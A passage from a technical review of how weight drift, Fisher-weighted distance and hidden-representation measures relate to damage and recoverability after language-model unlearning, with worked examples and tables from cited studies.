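$$\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{0.875}{\sqrt{1.24 \times 10^9}} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-5}.$$

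The larger has about 3.21 billion weights, which gives $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$. Its drift is 56% greater although its typical weight moved slightly less.

The effect is stronger between models that differ more in size. The same researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every feed-forward weight of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which produced a drift of 202. The same noise in the feed-forward layers of the smaller Llama would produce a drift of 57, because those layers have 0.8 billion weights instead of 10.2 billion.

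Relative L2 drift removes this dependence on $N$, since it equals the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square weight. It still depends on the typical size of a model's weights, which varies with its architecture and training.

### The spacing of 16-bit numbers

A change of $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ is so small that the number format can erase it. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), which uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the digits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers near a weight $w$ as

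$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The gap is therefore between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight. The other common 16-bit format, fp16, has 10 bits for the digits, so its gaps are one-eighth as wide over the range of typical weights. The 32-bit format fp32 has 23.

| Weight | Gap in bf16 | Gap in fp16 | Gap in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
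| 0.02 | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 0.2 | $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Rounding to the nearest number cancels any change smaller than half a gap. If a bf16 weight of 0.02 changes by $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, that is a fifth of a gap, and the weight returns to its old value. The same happens to nearly every weight above about 0.008. The root mean square is only an average, though, and the weights that moved further do change. (Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits still, can cancel larger changes.)

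How much rounding affects drift depends on when it happens. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that in mixed-precision training, the optimizer keeps an fp32 master copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until they are large enough to show in bf16. Rounding then changes the drift little. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) twice repeated a published training stage of the language model OLMo-2-1B with a master copy. Rounding the results to bf16 returned 48% of the weights to exactly their starting values, yet the drift before rounding was within 1% of the published bf16 model's drift.

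Without a master copy, rounding permanently erases small updates at every step. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured this in SmolVLA, a model that controls robots. An update of $10^{-5}$ cannot change a weight larger than about 0.004, and 88% of the weights Singh trained are larger than that. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, rounding erased at least 96% of the updates at every check. At the two lower learning rates in Shiromani's tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same recipe moved the model between 1.5 and 14 times as far with a master copy as without one. Two laboratories could therefore run the same unlearning method on the same model and report drifts that differ tenfold, if only one of them keeps a master copy.

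The format also affects counts of how many weights changed, which researchers use to tell dense updates from selective ones. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) warns against using a fixed threshold to decide whether a weight changed. With a threshold of $10^{-5}$, a weight of 0.0005 could move by two bf16 steps and still count as unchanged. The paper instead uses a threshold that scales with the weight's magnitude.

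Rounding can also make the final sum too small. If each of 1.24 billion weights changed by $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, each would add $6 \times 10^{-10}$ to the sum of squares. If a program added these terms one at a time in fp32, the total would stop growing at 1/64, where the gap between adjacent fp32 numbers is so wide that each new term is rounded away. The drift, which is the square root of the total, would then come out as 0.125 instead of 0.875. Summing in 64-bit numbers avoids the problem.

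### What to count, and what to compare it with

The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary and contains about a fifth of the weights of Llama-3.2-1B. In models that use the embedding matrix only for input, rows for tokens that never occur in the training text receive no gradient. Counting these rows barely changes the drift but increases $\|\theta_0\|$, so the relative drift falls. Many models, including Llama-3.2-1B, use the same matrix for input and output, and a script may count it twice by mistake.

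Normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady scale, also complicate the distance calculation. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, stores running averages of activations. These averages are saved in the same file as the weights, but they change whenever the model processes new data in training mode, even if no weight changes. Most current language models instead use RMSNorm, which has no running averages, only a multiplier for each feature. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows how to absorb these multipliers exactly into the next layer. For example, a multiplier of 2 followed by a matrix $W$ becomes a multiplier of 1 followed by $2W$, so the model computes the same thing even though the two files are far apart.

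Drift also needs a baseline, because harmless training moves weights too. Shiromani found that supervised fine-tuning, a normal step in making a base model useful, moved the weights of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 15% to 16% of their norm. TOFU allows a more direct comparison. After Llama-3.2-1B unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors by gradient ascent, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues measured a drift of 0.94 and a utility of 0.002. The retrained model, which perfect unlearning should reproduce, had a utility of 0.598 but was 2.98 away from the original, about three times as far. Much of that distance presumably comes from ordinary variation between two training runs, which use examples in different orders and produce different weights even when the resulting models behave alike.

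### An example of reporting: RAFT

*RAFT* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) reports relative distances for ordinary fine-tuning, not unlearning. Its method teaches a model a specialist domain, such as law, while trying to preserve the model's general abilities. It rewrites the training answers in a style closer to the model's own and adds a loss that keeps the model's predictions near the original's. On SmolLM3-3B, the mean relative L2 distance was 0.0524 after standard fine-tuning and 0.0458 after RAFT, which is 12.6% lower.

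RAFT also preserved more of the model's ability than standard fine-tuning. Averaged over five domains, the score on MS-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, was 68.0 for the original model, 61.5 after standard fine-tuning and 66.8 after RAFT. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, the scores were 31.2, 24.9 and 31.4, in the same order. Li and colleagues present the smaller distance as evidence of less forgetting, but acknowledge that distance isn't the only factor.

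Relative distances are the right measure for comparing models, but these two cannot show that moving less preserved the abilities. They come from two training methods on one model, and any two points that differ in both drift and damage will show a positive or negative relationship. RAFT also changed both the training answers and the loss, and either change could have protected the model's abilities and shortened the update as a side effect. A better test would shrink the standard update by 12.6% without changing its direction, then measure the abilities again. The mean may also hide a large change in a few layers.

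### Distance and the loss

The previous section estimated the change in the retain loss with a straight line. A second-order expansion adds the curvature. For the retain loss $L_r$ with gradient $g_r$,

$$L_r(\theta_0 + \Delta) - L_r(\theta_0) \;\approx\; g_r \cdot \Delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In the two-weight example with $\eta = 0.5$, the curvature term brings the predicted rise from 0.057 to 0.090, against a true rise of 0.106.

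Studies of forgetting often drop the gradient term. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, do so on the assumption that training on the old tasks had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. In unlearning this assumption is harder to defend. Suppose that the original model was at a minimum of its average loss on all the training data. Then the forget-set and retain-set gradients, weighted by the sizes of the two sets, would cancel:

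$$|F|\,g_f + |R|\,g_r = 0.$$

At a minimum of the loss on the full training data, the gradients on the forget set and the retain set could both be nonzero, but they would point in opposite directions. A small step of gradient ascent on the forget set would then lower the retain loss. Language models generally stop training before reaching such a minimum, and utility tests also cover material outside the training data. The gradient term can therefore be positive or negative, so the formula should include it.

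Distance enters the formula only through a bound. No update of a given length can do worse than follow both the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$:

$$L_r(\theta_0 + \Delta) - L_r(\theta_0) \;\le\; \|g_r\|\,\|\Delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The bound holds exactly if $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature anywhere between the old and new weights, and only approximately if researchers measure it just at the old weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the version without a gradient term to describe how sharp a minimum is.

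In a model with two weights, zero gradient, and curvatures of 100 and 0.01, a move of length 0.1 along the first direction raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. A move of the same length along the second direction raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.00005$. Both moves have the same L2 drift, but the first raises the loss 10,000 times as much. Even a move of length 1 along the second direction, which is ten times as long, raises the loss by only 0.005, a hundredth of the increase from the first move.

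When the weights move in a random direction, the expected rise in loss depends on the average curvature, not the greatest. If a few of a network's billion directions are steep and the rest are nearly flat, a random update can move the weights far while barely raising the loss. The noise that moved Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by an L2 distance of 202 lowered its MMLU score only from 78.8% to 77.8%. Unlearning updates follow gradients, which tend to have large components in steep directions, so there is no reason to expect an unlearning update of the same size to do as little damage.

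When there is no gradient term, moving the weights in a fixed direction raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. If RAFT's update had pointed in the same direction as the standard one, its 12.6% smaller drift would have reduced the rise in loss by roughly 24%. RAFT's drop on MS-Bench was 82% smaller than the standard update's. Test scores need not move in proportion to the loss, but the gap suggests that RAFT's benefit came mostly from a change of direction.

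### When the moves are not small

The quadratic formula describes small moves, and deep networks can depart from it quickly because each layer multiplies the changes made by the layers before it. If a function multiplies its input by two numbers and both grow by 10%, its output grows by 21%. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, proved a bound of this form for a plain network $f$ with $L$ layers:

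$$\frac{\|\tilde f(x) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|} \;\le\; C^L \Big[(1 + \epsilon_1)(1 + \epsilon_2)\cdots(1 + \epsilon_L) - 1\Big].$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the network after the update, $\epsilon_k$ is the relative drift of layer $k$, and $C$ depends on the nonlinear step and on how unevenly the weight matrices stretch their inputs. The theorem assumes that no weight matrix sends a nonzero input to zero and that the nonlinear step passes on at least a fixed share of every signal. Ordinary ReLU does not meet the second assumption.

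With $C = 1$, the most favourable case, a relative drift of 1% in each of 16 layers allows the output to change by up to 17%. A drift of 10% per layer allows a change of up to 360% in the same network, but only 21% in a two-layer one. For realistic matrices $C^L$ can be astronomically large, so the theorem gives no usable figure, but it does identify the relative drift of each layer as the relevant quantity. Bernstein and colleagues observed the predicted pattern when they moved the weights of networks trained on handwritten digits along the gradient. The loss grew almost exponentially with the distance moved in a 16-layer network and much more mildly in a two-layer one.

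### Fisher-weighted distance

Plain L2 drift counts every direction equally. A natural improvement is to weight each direction by how strongly it affects the model's predictions. The Fisher matrix does this:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)^\top\right],$$

where the average runs over texts $x$ and over next tokens $y$ drawn from the original model's own predictions. (This $F$ is a matrix, unlike the forget set $F$ above.) The Fisher-weighted distance is $\sqrt{\Delta^\top F \Delta}$, and for small updates its square is twice the KL divergence:

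$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_{\theta_0 + \Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta.$$

Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives a short proof. The KL divergence is zero when $\Delta = 0$ and can never be negative, so its expansion has no constant and no gradient term. Its curvature at that point is the average of $-\nabla^2 \log p$, which splits into two parts:

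$$-\nabla^2 \log p = -\frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} + (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^\top.$$

The first part averages to the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The second part averages to $F$.

For a language model, $\Delta^\top F \Delta$ is the variance of the changes in the next-token scores, weighted by the original probabilities and averaged over positions in the text. The harmless edit to two output weights of the two-word network raises both scores equally, so the variance and the Fisher-weighted distance are zero, although the L2 drift is 1. The edit that removed answer A raises B's score by 1 on the forget-set prompt, where the estimated KL divergence is 0.10 and the true value is 0.11. It raises B's score by 2 on the retain-set prompt, where the estimate is 0.09 and the true value is 0.17. The approximation ranks the two prompts in the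 wrong order because a score change of 2 is too large for it to be accurate.

A Fisher-weighted distance has no gradient term, so it measures how much a model has changed but not whether the change made it worse. An update that corrects the model's mistakes counts as much as one that introduces them.

The full matrix would have more than $10^{18}$ entries for a model with 1.24 billion weights. The common shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, which holds the average squared gradient of each weight, and compute $\sum_i F_{ii}\Delta_i^2$. Lin and colleagues track a version of this shortcut during training to decide which weights to protect. The shortcut leaves out interactions between weights. For the edit that raised both scores equally, it gives a KL divergence of 0.39, when the true value is zero.

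The error can also go the other way, and it can be very large. Shiromani computed $\Delta^\top F \Delta$ for several stages of ordinary training in published models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The computation uses the change in the scores along the update, so it doesn't need the full matrix. The table compares each result with the diagonal estimate and with a random update of the same L2 drift. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method NPO is based on.

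| Training stage | Relative L2 drift | KL compared with a random update | KL compared with the diagonal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| late pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 times | 0.8–0.9 times |
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5–6 times | 3–3.5 times |
| reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 390–1,500 times | 350–1,200 times |
| DPO | 0.0001–0.001 | 380–23,000 times | 490–9,800 times |

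A stretch of pretraining moved the model's weights by more than a third of their norm, in a direction that affected its predictions no more than a random one would. DPO moved the weights at most slightly more than a thousandth as far, but in directions where each unit of distance affected its predictions far more.

Such differences also arise between updates of the same kind. When DPO started from the same OLMo-2-1B checkpoint and reached the same relative drift, the developers' settings produced about five times the KL divergence of plain settings. This was mainly because of the developers' choice of loss and their larger batch size (the number of examples per step).

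In Shiromani's fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the estimated KL divergence per unit of squared distance fell steadily as training went on. At one learning rate, a tenfold increase in distance multiplied the estimated KL divergence by about 5, whereas moving in a fixed direction would have multiplied it by 100. These runs did not include unlearning, and gradient ascent may behave differently because its late steps can keep moving the weights in nearly the same direction.

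### Moving the weights without changing the model

Some moves have no effect at any distance. Take two layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

For any $c > 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying $W_1$ by $c$ and dividing $W_2$ by $c$ therefore gives

$$\tfrac{1}{c}W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(cW_1 x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x),$$

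the same function, while the L2 drift is

$$\sqrt{(c-1)^2\,\|W_1\|_F^2 + (1 - 1/c)^2\,\|W_2\|_F^2}.$$

If the two-word network had a ReLU after its first layer, $c = 2$ would give a drift of 2.5 and $c = 10$ a drift of 22, without changing any output probability. Both drifts are larger than that of the harmful edit, which was 1.

Current language models rarely use ReLU but have similar symmetries. Many use SwiGLU feed-forward layers, which apply two matrices to the input, multiply the results, and pass the product through a third matrix. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that multiplying one of the first two (the "up" matrix) by $c$ and dividing the third by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. In layers that use GELU, another common function, such rescaling preserves the output only approximately. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that each attention head's query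 and key matrices can also be rescaled against each other without changing the output, as can its value and output matrices.

Rescaling also changes the curvatures. Dinh and colleagues proved that it can make the greatest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing the function the model computes. A large $\lambda_{\max}$ may therefore reflect how a model's weights are scaled, and the same update can be harmless to one copy of a model but badly damage a rescaled copy. *Path-SGD* (2015) gives an example in which two equivalent networks compute very different functions after a single update.

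Unlearning is unlikely to move the weights far along these directions unless it is designed to. The loss is constant under rescaling, so its gradient has no component in these directions, and a small step of plain gradient descent does not move the weights along them. Optimizers such as AdamW adjust each weight's step separately and can cause some drift this way. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses symmetries to move the weights of unlearned image classifiers away from the originals while preserving their predictions, so that an attacker who compares the two sets of weights learns less about the deleted data. In a model treated this way, a large drift results from the defence and does not indicate damage.

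Language models also tolerate large weight changes that are only approximately neutral. DARE, a technique for compressing an update, keeps each weight's change with probability $p$, divides the kept changes by $p$ and discards the rest. This multiplies the expected squared drift by $1/p$, so keeping 10% of the changes makes the drift about three times as large. When Shiromani applied DARE at that setting to a reinforcement-learning update of OLMo-2-1B, the KL divergence between the compressed and uncompressed models was only 2% of the divergence the update itself had caused. Keeping 1% of the changes made the drift ten times as large and raised the KL divergence to 22% of the update's.

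### What drift can bound and what it cannot rank

A small enough drift guarantees little damage if the gradient and the greatest curvature are known. With a gradient of zero and a greatest curvature of 100, as in the worked example, an L2 drift below 0.014 cannot raise the loss by more than 0.01. But the same formula allows a drift of 0.875 to raise the loss by 38. A model that gives each of Llama-3.2's 128,256 tokens the same probability has a loss of 11.8, so at the distances that unlearning produces, such a bound would not rule out even damage that severe.

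A large drift doesn't necessarily raise the loss, because the update may move the weights in directions where the loss is flat or along a symmetry that leaves it unchanged.

If the gradient term is small, an update with drift $d_1$ and curvature $k_1$ along its direction does more damage than one with drift $d_2$ and curvature $k_2$ exactly when $k_1 d_1^2 > k_2 d_2^2$. The longer update is therefore certain to do more damage only if the ratio of the distances exceeds the square root of the ratio of the curvatures. Shiromani's two DPO recipes differed about fivefold in their effect at equal drift, so the milder one would have to move more than twice as far to change the model's predictions as much. Supervised fine-tuning and a typical DPO update differ several hundredfold in effect, so their distances would have to differ by a factor of about 25. Drift is therefore most likely to rank damage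 correctly among checkpoints of a single run, or among runs that share a starting model, a method and a number format.

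## Measurements of hidden representations after unlearning

Updating a model's weights changes its predictions by changing its hidden representations, so the representations may show damage that neither weight distance nor test scores reveal. Xu and colleagues compared the hidden representations of the same inputs before unlearning, after unlearning, and after brief retraining to find out which collapsed models had permanently lost their abilities. They did not report L2 drift, but they varied the learning rate and the number of unlearning requests, and raising either should normally increase it.

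### Four measures and their blind spots

Two of the measures come from principal component analysis (PCA). For a set of hidden representations, the first principal component is the direction along which they vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the first two components of a layer's hidden representations in the original model.

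PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between $c_1$ and the first principal component in the updated model. It is 1 if the main axis has not turned and 0 if it has turned by 90 degrees. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so −1 and 1 describe the same axis, although Xu and colleagues interpret values near −1 as a reversal of direction.

PCA shift tracks the average hidden representation, $\mu$ before the update and $\mu'$ after it, within the plane of $c_1$ and $c_2$. The length of the shift in one layer is

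$$d = \sqrt{\big((\mu' - \mu)\cdot c_1\big)^2 + \big((\mu' - \mu)\cdot c_2\big)^2},$$

and the mean PCA distance is the average of $d$ over all layers. The third measure is CKA, calculated for each layer separately.

Suppose that four prompts in the two-word network have the hidden representations $(1,1)$, $(5,1)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,2)$. Their average is $(3,1)$, and the two principal components are simply the directions of $h_1$ and $h_2$. Here is how three different changes would affect the measures:

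| Change to the four representations | PCA similarity | PCA distance | CKA | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add 10 to every $h_1$ | 1 | 10 | 1 | word A gets nearly all the probability on every prompt |
| set every $h_2$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | word B's score no longer depends on the prompt |
| rotate all four by 90° around their average | 0 | 0 | 1 | what used to vary A's score now varies B's |

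CKA subtracts the average representation, so a shift common to all inputs doesn't affect it. PCA distance depends only on the average, so it stays at zero when the representations change but their average doesn't. In the second row, one direction is lost completely, but all three measures barely change.

The fourth measure is the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, whose entries are large for weights that strongly affect the predictions. Xu and colleagues interpret a general fall in these entries as a sign that the loss has become flat and the weights matter less, but entries can also shrink for other reasons. They are small when a model predicts a text confidently and correctly. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10, one of the symmetries described earlier, makes the first layer's entries a hundred times smaller without changing any prediction.

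### Two collapses that look alike from outside

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues used forget sets of scientific abstracts and computer code for Yi-6B, and of mathematics problems for Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested six methods: gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with either of the two usual retain losses, NPO with and without a KL retain loss, and training on random labels. The mathematics task had no clear retain set, so they tested only the three methods without a retain loss on it. Each model received a single unlearning request or a series of up to 100. The researchers then retrained it briefly on as much text as the forget set contained.

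After a single unlearning request, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in nearly every layer. PCA similarity dipped slightly in the earliest and last layers, but retraining removed these dips.

A hundred requests caused much larger changes. The table covers the gradient-ascent runs on Yi-6B described earlier, with retraining on the forget set, and adds a third learning rate, two outside tests and the mean PCA distance for forget-set text. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 20%, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

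| Learning rate | Stage | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 73.1 | 39.6 | 0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | unlearned | 16.8 | 14.4 | 69.5 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| | retrained | 80.8 | 65.2 | 73.4 | 39.9 | 2.1 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | unlearned | 9.1 | 6.2 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| | retrained | 80.0 | 65.0 | 70.2 | 39.9 | 1.4 |
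| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | unlearned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 133 |
| | retrained | 2.1 | 1.8 | 19.7 | 0.0 | 105 |

The models unlearned at learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ performed equally badly on both tests of their outputs, but their hidden representations differed. At the lower rate, PCA similarity stayed fairly high, the shifts were limited, and CKA remained stable and recovered with retraining. At the higher rate, CKA fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there, and the Fisher values in the middle and later layers dropped by several orders of magnitude and did not recover. The damage was hardly selective, since the representations of retain-set text moved almost as far as those of forget-set text (a mean PCA distance of 121 against 133).

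In the $3 \times 10^{-6}$ run, retain-set accuracy fell by 51 percentage points but CommonsenseQA accuracy fell by only 3.6, so retain-set accuracy may be a misleading measure of utility. Gradient ascent can give a few irrelevant tokens very high scores. This would ruin the model's predictions when it can choose any token, without changing how it ranks the answers in a multiple-choice test.

The learning rate at which recovery fails also depends on the model and task. On Qwen-2.5-7B, six requests at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ cut the GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero, and retraining raised it to 83.2%. Yi-6B recovered fully from 100 requests at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but in the same setting Qwen's GSM8K score stayed at zero after retraining, whether the unlearning method was gradient ascent, NPO or random labels.

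### Retraining can do harm of its own

Retraining at the high learning rate can itself damage an ability, so it is an unreliable test of whether the ability survived unlearning. Six unlearning requests at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, using gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, lowered Yi-6B's GSM8K score only from 39.6% to 37.8%. Retraining, which was meant to restore the score, cut it to 7.3% and lowered retain-set accuracy from 64.0% to 54.4%. With NPO, the GSM8K score was 24.7% after unlearning and 2.0% after retraining.

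Xu and colleagues list each retrained model under the learning rate used for its unlearning. If they also retrained at that rate, the retraining may be partly responsible for the failure to recover at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Retraining the collapsed models at a lower rate would separate its effect from that of the unlearning. The models might also recover with longer retraining, since "irreversible" here means only that they did not recover within a retraining budget the size of the forget set.

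The successful recoveries have a different ambiguity. At a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-6}$, gradient ascent brought Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy down to zero. Xu and colleagues then retrained it on different amounts and kinds of text:

| Retraining text, as a share of the forget set's size | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
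| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Unrelated text cannot teach the contents of the forget set, so the model must still have held most of what it needed to score 65.7%. But much of that may have been general skill. If accuracy here means the share of next tokens predicted correctly, a model that is good at English and code would get many of them right without having seen these abstracts. The original model scored 65.5% on the retain set. Without a model retrained without the forget set for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the recovered accuracy comes from memory of the abstracts and how much from general skill.

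The return of fluency is good for utility because it means the collapse had suppressed the ability without destroying it. But retraining on the retain set, the obvious way to restore a damaged model, also brought forget-set accuracy back to within about three points of the original.

Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten material without retraining. They rephrased the prompts, added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions), supplied five examples from the forget set, and quantized the weights to 4 bits. Forget-set accuracy never exceeded 0.03%.

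### Four regimes

The 2026 version of the paper sorts these outcomes into four regimes. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if brief retraining restores accuracy on the forget set.

Gradient ascent caused catastrophic forgetting that was reversible at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and irreversible at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. UnDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. After 100 unlearning requests at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, accuracy was 46.5% on the forget set and 59.4% on the retain set, and retraining returned both to within a percentage point of their original values or above them.

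The remaining regime, irreversible and non-catastrophic, is the goal of unlearning, but the main experiments produced no example of it. Xu and colleagues came closest with WAGLE, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forgetting task. In one test, it lowered forget-set accuracy to 27.8% and retain-set accuracy to 51.4%, and retraining on unrelated text raised them only to 31.5% and 53.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because the 14-point loss on the retain set is substantial and unrelated text was the weakest of the three kinds of retraining text. In the experiment above, a tenth as much text from the forget set restored slightly more than unrelated text did.

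The definition of reversibility uses only the forget set, so it is an imperfect guide to lasting damage. After 100 requests at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, RMU left Yi-6B with 2.3% accuracy on the forget set and 5.1% on the retain set. Retraining raised these to 45.5% and 56.8%. The forgetting counts as irreversible because forget-set accuracy was still far below the original 78.9%, but retain-set accuracy had mostly recovered.

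### Does distance predict recovery?

Xu and colleagues propose the mean PCA distance as an early warning. In the gradient-ascent runs on Yi-6B, accuracy was very low at every learning rate, but the distance was more than ten times as large in the model that did not recover. Across four random seeds, the 95% interval for the distance was 60 to 206 in that model, compared with 2 to 21 in the model with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

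The paper's other results allow a harder test. In every run in the table below, the model received 100 unlearning requests and was then retrained on the forget set. AltPO trains the model away from the original answers and toward alternative ones.

| Model and method | Learning rate | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.3 | 20.6 → 43.6 |
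| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.6 | 0.0 → 77.2 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 11.5 | 9.1 → 80.0 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 31.7 | 0.0 → 79.2 |
| Yi-6B, AltPO | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 31.8 | 4.8 → 52.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 33.9 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 40.4 | 48.4 → 77.0 |
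| Qwen3-14B, NPO | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 49.5 | 30.1 → 45.2 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 133 | 0.0 → 2.1 |

Among runs with the same model and method, those with greater distances recovered worse. This pattern does not hold across methods and models. The run with the smallest distance in the table recovered poorly, while one with a distance of 40.4 recovered well. Of three runs with distances between 31 and 34, one recovered fully, one partly and one not at all.

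The learning rate predicts recovery in these nine runs better than the distance does. Every run at $6 \times 10^{-6}$ or below recovered, and none at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ or above did. A developer already knows the learning rate, so to add information, the distance would have to distinguish between runs with the same learning rate. Its success on Yi-6B doesn't show that it can, because those runs differed only in learning rate.

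The mean PCA distance is a poor way to compare models, partly because it depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers. A single layer with large activations can dominate the average. Dividing each layer's shift by the original spread of its representations would remove part of the problem.

Even among versions of the same model, one whose representations have moved further from the originals can be more accurate. The Yi-6B model that recovered from RMU scored 56.8% on the retain set, although its retain-set representations were still at a distance of 17.9 from the originals. After gradient ascent at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the distance was only 8.8, but retain-set accuracy was 6.2%. Later layers can adapt to representations that have moved, so a model may work well even if those representations don't move back.

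### The layer-perturbation argument

Why should a collapse become irreversible above a certain size of update? Xu and colleagues argue from the way changes compound across layers, as described in the previous section. Take two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, ignore the nonlinear step between them, and let unlearning add $E_1$ and $E_2$. The change in the output is

$$(W_2 + E_2)(W_1 + E_1)x - W_2W_1x = E_2W_1x + W_2E_1x + E_2E_1x.$$

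The first two terms each involve a change in one layer, while the last appears only when both layers change. A deeper network has similar combined terms for every group of two or more layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that small updates produce mainly single-layer terms, which can distort the outputs while leaving the representations recoverable. They argue that in large updates the combined terms accumulate and make the damage permanent.

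If each of the $L$ layers has a relative drift of $\epsilon$ and the matrices don't amplify the changes, the single-layer terms add up to at most about $L\epsilon$ relative to the original output, and the pair terms to about $\tfrac{1}{2}L(L-1)\epsilon^2$. In a 32-layer network, the pair terms become as large as the single-layer terms at a relative drift of about 6.5% per layer. At 0.1%, they are less than 2% as large. The gradient-ascent updates to Llama-3.2 in the previous section changed the typical weight by about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is roughly 0.1% of a weight of 0.02. A hundred requests at a high learning rate could move the weights much further. But the experiments measured activations, not the sizes of $E_1$, $E_2$, etc., so they don't show that the combined terms had become important when recovery failed.

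The argument also has a gap, because the expansion describes how much the output changes, while recovery depends on whether a short period of training can find weights that work. A large change may be easy to undo. In the earlier example, adding 10 to every $h_1$ ruins the predictions, but subtracting 10 from word A's score repairs them. A small change could also destroy a detail that the retraining text doesn't train the model to restore.

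The part of the argument about outputs is better supported. A slight change in the last layers can change which token scores highest, so accuracy can collapse while earlier representations stay almost the same.

### What the first principal components leave out

Xu and colleagues use the Davis–Kahan theorem to connect the size of an update with PCA similarity. The theorem limits how far the first principal component can turn, based on the size of the change divided by the gap between the largest and second-largest variances. A small change can't turn a dominant component far, but a component that hasn't turned doesn't imply a small change, because a direction with most of the variance can stay in place while the representations change greatly in all the others. When the two largest variances are nearly equal, even a tiny change can turn the first component by 90 degrees.

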